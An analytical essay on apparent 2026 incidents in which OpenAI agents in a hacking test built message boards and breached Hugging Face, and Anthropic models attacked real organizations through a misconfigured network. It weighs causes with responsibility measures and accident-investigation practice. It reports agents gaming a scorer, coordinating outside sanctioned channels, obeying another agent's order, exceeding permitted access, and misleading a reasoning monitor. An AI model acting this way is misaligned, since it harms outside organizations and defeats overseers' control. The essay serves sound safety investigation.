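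Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The agents soon worked out the flags, but they expected a scorer to check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

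OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more weight to training and safeguards. Cheating and serious unauthorized communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. OpenAI had also left its usual safeguards off for the test, and nobody was monitoring the agents' written reasoning. In its longer technical report, OpenAI nevertheless calls the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" and names three, none of which is a decision that a person made: impossible tasks, persistence over long runs, and messages between models.

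In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) argues that talk of agents "going rogue" hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the attack possible. On June 27, on-call staff traced a security alert to agents using the package service as a message board, and advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 4, the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on July 7, but the leaders of that response did not know about the message board, and agents built a new one the next day. Singh thinks each team saw only its own kind of problem, such as odd model behavior or a broken service, and nobody judged the test as a whole.

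These accounts, taken together, give eight factors.

| Factor | Evidence that it mattered | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 22% that no OpenAI model had ever solved | test environment |
| Trained tendencies to persist, cheat and contact other agents | cheating and serious unauthorized contact rose during training | training |
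| A shared service that could carry messages | together, agents achieved things they probably could not have achieved alone | test environment |
| A route to the internet | agents could not have reached Hugging Face without one | test environment |
| No customer-facing instructions or safeguards | in later tests, the usual instructions and software cut attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold | test environment |
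| No monitoring of the agents' reasoning | OpenAI's current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach | monitoring |
| Continuing after warnings | staff knew about a message board two weeks before the attack | organization |
| Weaknesses at Hugging Face | agents used exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws | Hugging Face's security |

### Which sets does the evidence support?

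We know the eight factors together were enough to cause the attack because it happened, but it is less certain that all eight were needed. A route to the internet was a but-for cause, but perhaps no single flaw in the package service was. After OpenAI closed one route in early July, agents found another within days. An engineer who fixed only the flaw used in the attack could easily be repeating the mistake of closing one route and leaving others open.

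The agent that started the main message board was probably replaceable too. Other agents had set up a separate board about five hours earlier, and the founder of the main one didn't know about it. Agents had also built boards in May and June, so improvised message boards were not rare, although the whole sequence of events may have been.

The evidence on safeguards is stronger because OpenAI tested the same kind of task with and without its usual instructions. Even so, a 100-fold reduction might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, so a few might still have tried, and one agent's discovery could spread quickly to hundreds of others.

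Monitoring and the response to warnings may have been overdetermined. A monitor prevents an attack only if someone stops the test after an alert. If the other six factors were present, the attack would go ahead if

nobody monitored the agents OR nobody stopped the test after an alert.

The failure then has two minimal sufficient sets, one with the missing monitor and one with the weak response. The evidence supports the first, because no alert about the agents' reasoning reached anyone before the attack. The second is conjecture. Staff had let a test continue on June 27, but that one decision doesn't show what they would have done two weeks later. If the second set was also sufficient, the missing monitor and the weak response each have a Chockler–Halpern score of 1/2, and repairing only one of them would not have prevented the failure.

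OpenAI now requires monitoring of reasoning for its more capable models when they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Singh also wants a safety team to review what researchers and security staff have found before a test restarts, and to have the power to refuse the restart.

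The investigators also disagree somewhat about the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents that were trying to find solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think that learning about the scorer mattered more. Hiding the answers better would help if OpenAI is right, but if Wijk and colleagues are right, it might help more to tell agents how their work will be scored and to give them credit for reporting a broken task. OpenAI plans to train its models to report broken tasks.

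### Seven hundred agents and one training process

Each of the 700 agents contributed to the attack, but most of them had hundreds of possible substitutes. Suppose that any one agent could have carried out the attack alone, and that a differently trained model would not have attacked at all. The attack then happens if

trained tendency AND (agent 1 OR agent 2 OR … OR agent 700),

where each numbered factor means that OpenAI ran that agent. To make agent 1 decisive, we have to remove the other 699, so its Chockler–Halpern score is 1/700. If the attack needed at least 100 agents, each would score 1/601. The training scores 1 in both cases, because changing it changes every agent at once.

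Other measures also give each agent a tiny score, but they disagree about the agents as a group.

| Measure | Training | Each agent | All 700 agents, added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler–Halpern score | 1 | 1/700 | 1 |
| Deegan–Packel index | 1/2 | 1/1,400 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 700/701 | 1/490,700 | 1/701 |

The Shapley value assigns almost all the responsibility to the training because, when the causes are added in random order, the training completes the attack unless it comes before all 700 agents. An agent's low score shows only that others could have replaced it. The agent may still have done a great deal. For example, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials and later discovered the first way into the company's servers.

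The training's score of 1 depends on the assumption that different training would have prevented the attack. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) provides some support for this. Anthropic's researchers built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and tested eight of the company's production models in it. None of them attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that the researchers had deliberately trained in environments that encourage cheating attacked in 38% of runs.

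The simulation used different models from the real attack and made the break-in easier, so it can't show how OpenAI's model would have behaved after different training. OpenAI restricted access to that model after the incident, and Wijk and colleagues could not run it. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, powered about 5% of the agents. If those agents could have carried out the attack without the others, changing only the main model's training would not have prevented it, and that training would have a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

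The agents shared other factors besides training, such as the package service they all used, which also scores 1 if the attack depended on it. The Chockler–Halpern score therefore doesn't show whether an overseer should start with the training or the service. It helps to consider where else each factor could cause trouble. A safer package service protects only the tests that use it, while a trained tendency can affect a model wherever people use it. OpenAI never meant to release the main model, but it found that agents had learned to use improvised channels during the training of several models.

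The agents' shared training did not fully determine their behavior. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack, but some refused because they judged it unethical. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI now wants to train its models to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents.

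### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's incidents each involved agents working alone. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organizations' systems during exercises similar to ExploitGym's, in environments built by the testing company Irregular. It reported a fourth case in September. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

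Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated. In September, it concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on those statements. Its researchers now think the models reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that conflicted with what they were doing, and pursued their tasks recklessly. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still presented the misconfiguration as the cause, "not a model deciding to break out."

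The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, so the internet connection was a but-for cause. But it was far from sufficient, since Anthropic's first review found attacks on real organizations in six of the 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The misconfiguration and the models' conduct therefore belong to the same sufficient set of causes, and fixing either would have prevented the incidents.

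Fixing only the network is easier, but isolation alone isn't enough, because a model can have internet access for good reasons. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model still took unauthorized actions.

Anthropic also has better evidence about why the models acted as they did, because its researchers could run them again. They returned to points in the original transcripts, changed one thing and let the model continue.

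| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | stronger signs that the target was real | it took harmful steps about as often as before |
| Claude Mythos 5 | an unmistakable statement that the target was live | it always abandoned its original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | a reminder of which systems it could touch | it stopped in 90% of runs, but only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier |
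| Claude Opus 4.7 | a record showing that the target was a real business | it acted against the target in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | a notice that access was forbidden | the rate fell to 23% |
| Internal research model | permission to end a broken task without penalty | it always gave up within four turns of losing its target |

The same misconfiguration exposed different problems. Claude Opus 4.7 already recognized that its target was real, so better evidence of reality made no difference, but it had not checked whether it had permission. The internal research model would have stopped if it had been allowed to. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work. A report that listed only "misaligned model" as the cause would miss the broken command, which is probably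 much easier to fix.

These re-runs are limited because another model simulated some of the outside systems' responses, and because each run began partway through a transcript that might already have contained misconduct. They also don't explain how the models came to behave this way. Anthropic searched Claude Mythos 5's training for the origin of its biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Mild forms of that reasoning appeared in training but did not become more common as training went on.

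One of Anthropic's tests is also a warning for OpenAI, which is relying more on monitors that read its models' reasoning. An Anthropic monitor of this kind flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions, because it relied on the model's claims about a simulation and found nothing wrong. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

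### How accident investigators list causes

Investigators of plane and train crashes have dealt with similar problems for decades. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin and colleagues developed why–because analysis, which represents an accident as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The investigator checks that each cause was necessary for its effect and that all the causes of an effect were together sufficient for it.

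The method suits the Anthropic incidents, where each main factor seems to have been necessary. It works less well for the deleted database. The model's command passes the first test but is not sufficient alone, and each other factor that could help complete the graph fails the first test. An investigator could add one combined factor, "nothing could stop the command", which passes both tests. The graph would then need a note explaining that there were two separate reasons for this.

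Many accident reports avoid naming a single root cause. Transport investigators in Australia and Canada list contributing factors separately from problems that increased risk but did not contribute to the accident. In the deletion case, a careless approval that came too late to matter would go on the second list. The US National Transportation Safety Board, by contrast, has to determine a "probable cause", although this can have several parts.

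Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that blame undermines safety. Once investigators have found someone to blame, they tend to stop asking why that person's actions seemed sensible at the time. People who fear blame also report fewer problems. Leveson treats an accident as a failure to keep a whole system, including its managers and regulators, within safe limits.

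On this approach, an investigator who calls the advice of OpenAI's on-call staff a mistake would still ask what the staff knew on June 27, whether they had the authority to stop the test, and what they would have lost by stopping it.

Leveson's approach also challenges minimal sets. A factor in a set is either present or absent, but safety practices often weaken gradually. Singh makes a related point using sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 Challenger disaster. NASA engineers and managers repeatedly judged known problems with the space shuttle to be manageable, and each decision to fly made the next one easier. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. An investigator can add "OpenAI resumed testing on July 7" to a set, but that factor alone doesn't explain why resuming seemed reasonable.

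### Hindsight and the choice of questions

People who know the outcome of an event tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war and estimate the probability of several outcomes. Those told that a particular outcome had occurred gave it a higher probability, even when he asked them to ignore that information.

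Hindsight bias matters when judging OpenAI's response to what Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) calls warning signs. OpenAI seems unsure how harshly to judge itself. In its blog post, it concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals should have triggered an earlier response, while the technical report published the same day says they "could have". The leaders who dealt with the crash on July 5 have a reasonable defense, because they didn't know about the message board. Hindsight bias is a weaker defense for the decision on June 27, because the staff who made it had already connected the alert to the board.

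Hindsight can also make a proposed fix look more effective than it is. OpenAI used its knowledge of the incident to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behavior in past runs, but a monitor that would have caught that attack may do worse on a future one.

Investigators also tend to find the kind of cause they look for. In a 2009 study of eight Swedish manuals for accident investigators, Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel found that each manual's assumptions about how accidents happen shaped which causes its users would look for, and so which repairs they would recommend.

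The accounts of the 2026 incidents fit this pattern. Sophos sells protection against break-ins, and McKerchar's post on its website, *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, calls the Hugging Face attack "more of a containment story than an attacker story". Singh studies how organizations oversee AI, and found a failure of oversight. Neither account is wrong, but neither is enough for someone deciding what to change.

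The scope of an investigation can have the same effect. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to study the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration. Their scope excluded how training had produced that behavior, OpenAI's safeguards, and its planned repairs. At OpenAI's request, they also asked whether ExploitGym had contributed, which was a good question, and they found that it had. But someone who read only their report could easily conclude that impossible tasks mattered more than OpenAI's decisions, which the investigators had very little opportunity to study.

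Their tools may also have introduced a bias. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the transcripts because these were so long, even though instances of the same model had joined the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and once failed to make clear that an agent's behavior was malicious. They didn't catch it lying, but aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

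### A working rule

These cases suggest a rule for investigators with three parts:

- Report every minimal sufficient set that the evidence supports, and label the ones that are conjecture.
- Mark any factor that belongs to several sets or affects many agents.
- Keep the inquiry into safety separate from the inquiry into fault.

For the deleted database, an investigator following the rule would report both {m, p} and {m, f, r} and mark the model's command. For Hugging Face, the investigator would report one well-supported set and a second set in which staff don't act on an alert, and would mark the training and the package service.

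Listing every minimal sufficient set has drawbacks. If any one of 700 agents could have carried out the attack, there are 700 sets that differ only in the agent, so investigators would have to group similar agents. A long list can also make it harder to see what matters most, and a company can follow twenty easy recommendations while ignoring a difficult one. Checking whether a set was sufficient may take many re-runs, or be impossible if the model is no longer available. Labeling a set as conjecture requires judging how much evidence is enough, so two careful investigators could still produce different lists.

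Marking common factors can also mislead. Training affects everything a model does, so investigators could mark it after every failure. That would be of little use unless they could identify which part of the training to change, and in the case of biased reasoning, Anthropic could not identify that part.

The third part of the rule comes from aviation. Under international rules, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to decide who is to blame or liable. US law bars people who sue for damages from using the National Transportation Safety Board's reports as evidence, though they can use the facts its staff collect. These restrictions are meant to encourage witnesses to speak openly, but people involved in an accident can still face consequences. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four employees of an air traffic control company over a 2002 mid-air collision,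 after a separate safety investigation had finished.

AI companies currently have no such protection. California sued OpenAI less than three months after the company published its technical report, and other companies may now be tempted to publish less. But if safety reports were protected, a company might put embarrassing facts in one to keep them out of court. Protecting investigators' conclusions but not the underlying facts, as US aviation law does, reduces this danger.

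Singh's criticism suggests that an inquiry without blame also risks leaving out the company's decisions. But a safety report can list "OpenAI resumed testing without reviewing the message board" as a factor and describe what would have happened otherwise. A court can then decide whether resuming was careless.

Separation also works better when the investigator doesn't depend on the company. Aviation investigators have legal powers to obtain evidence, but Wijk and colleagues were at OpenAI by invitation, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

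According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. Anthropic has since given METR eight weeks to investigate its four incidents, with a possible extension. METR can interview employees, who may share confidential information, and can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. This access should let it look for causes beyond the models' behavior, but it needed Anthropic's permission to investigate.
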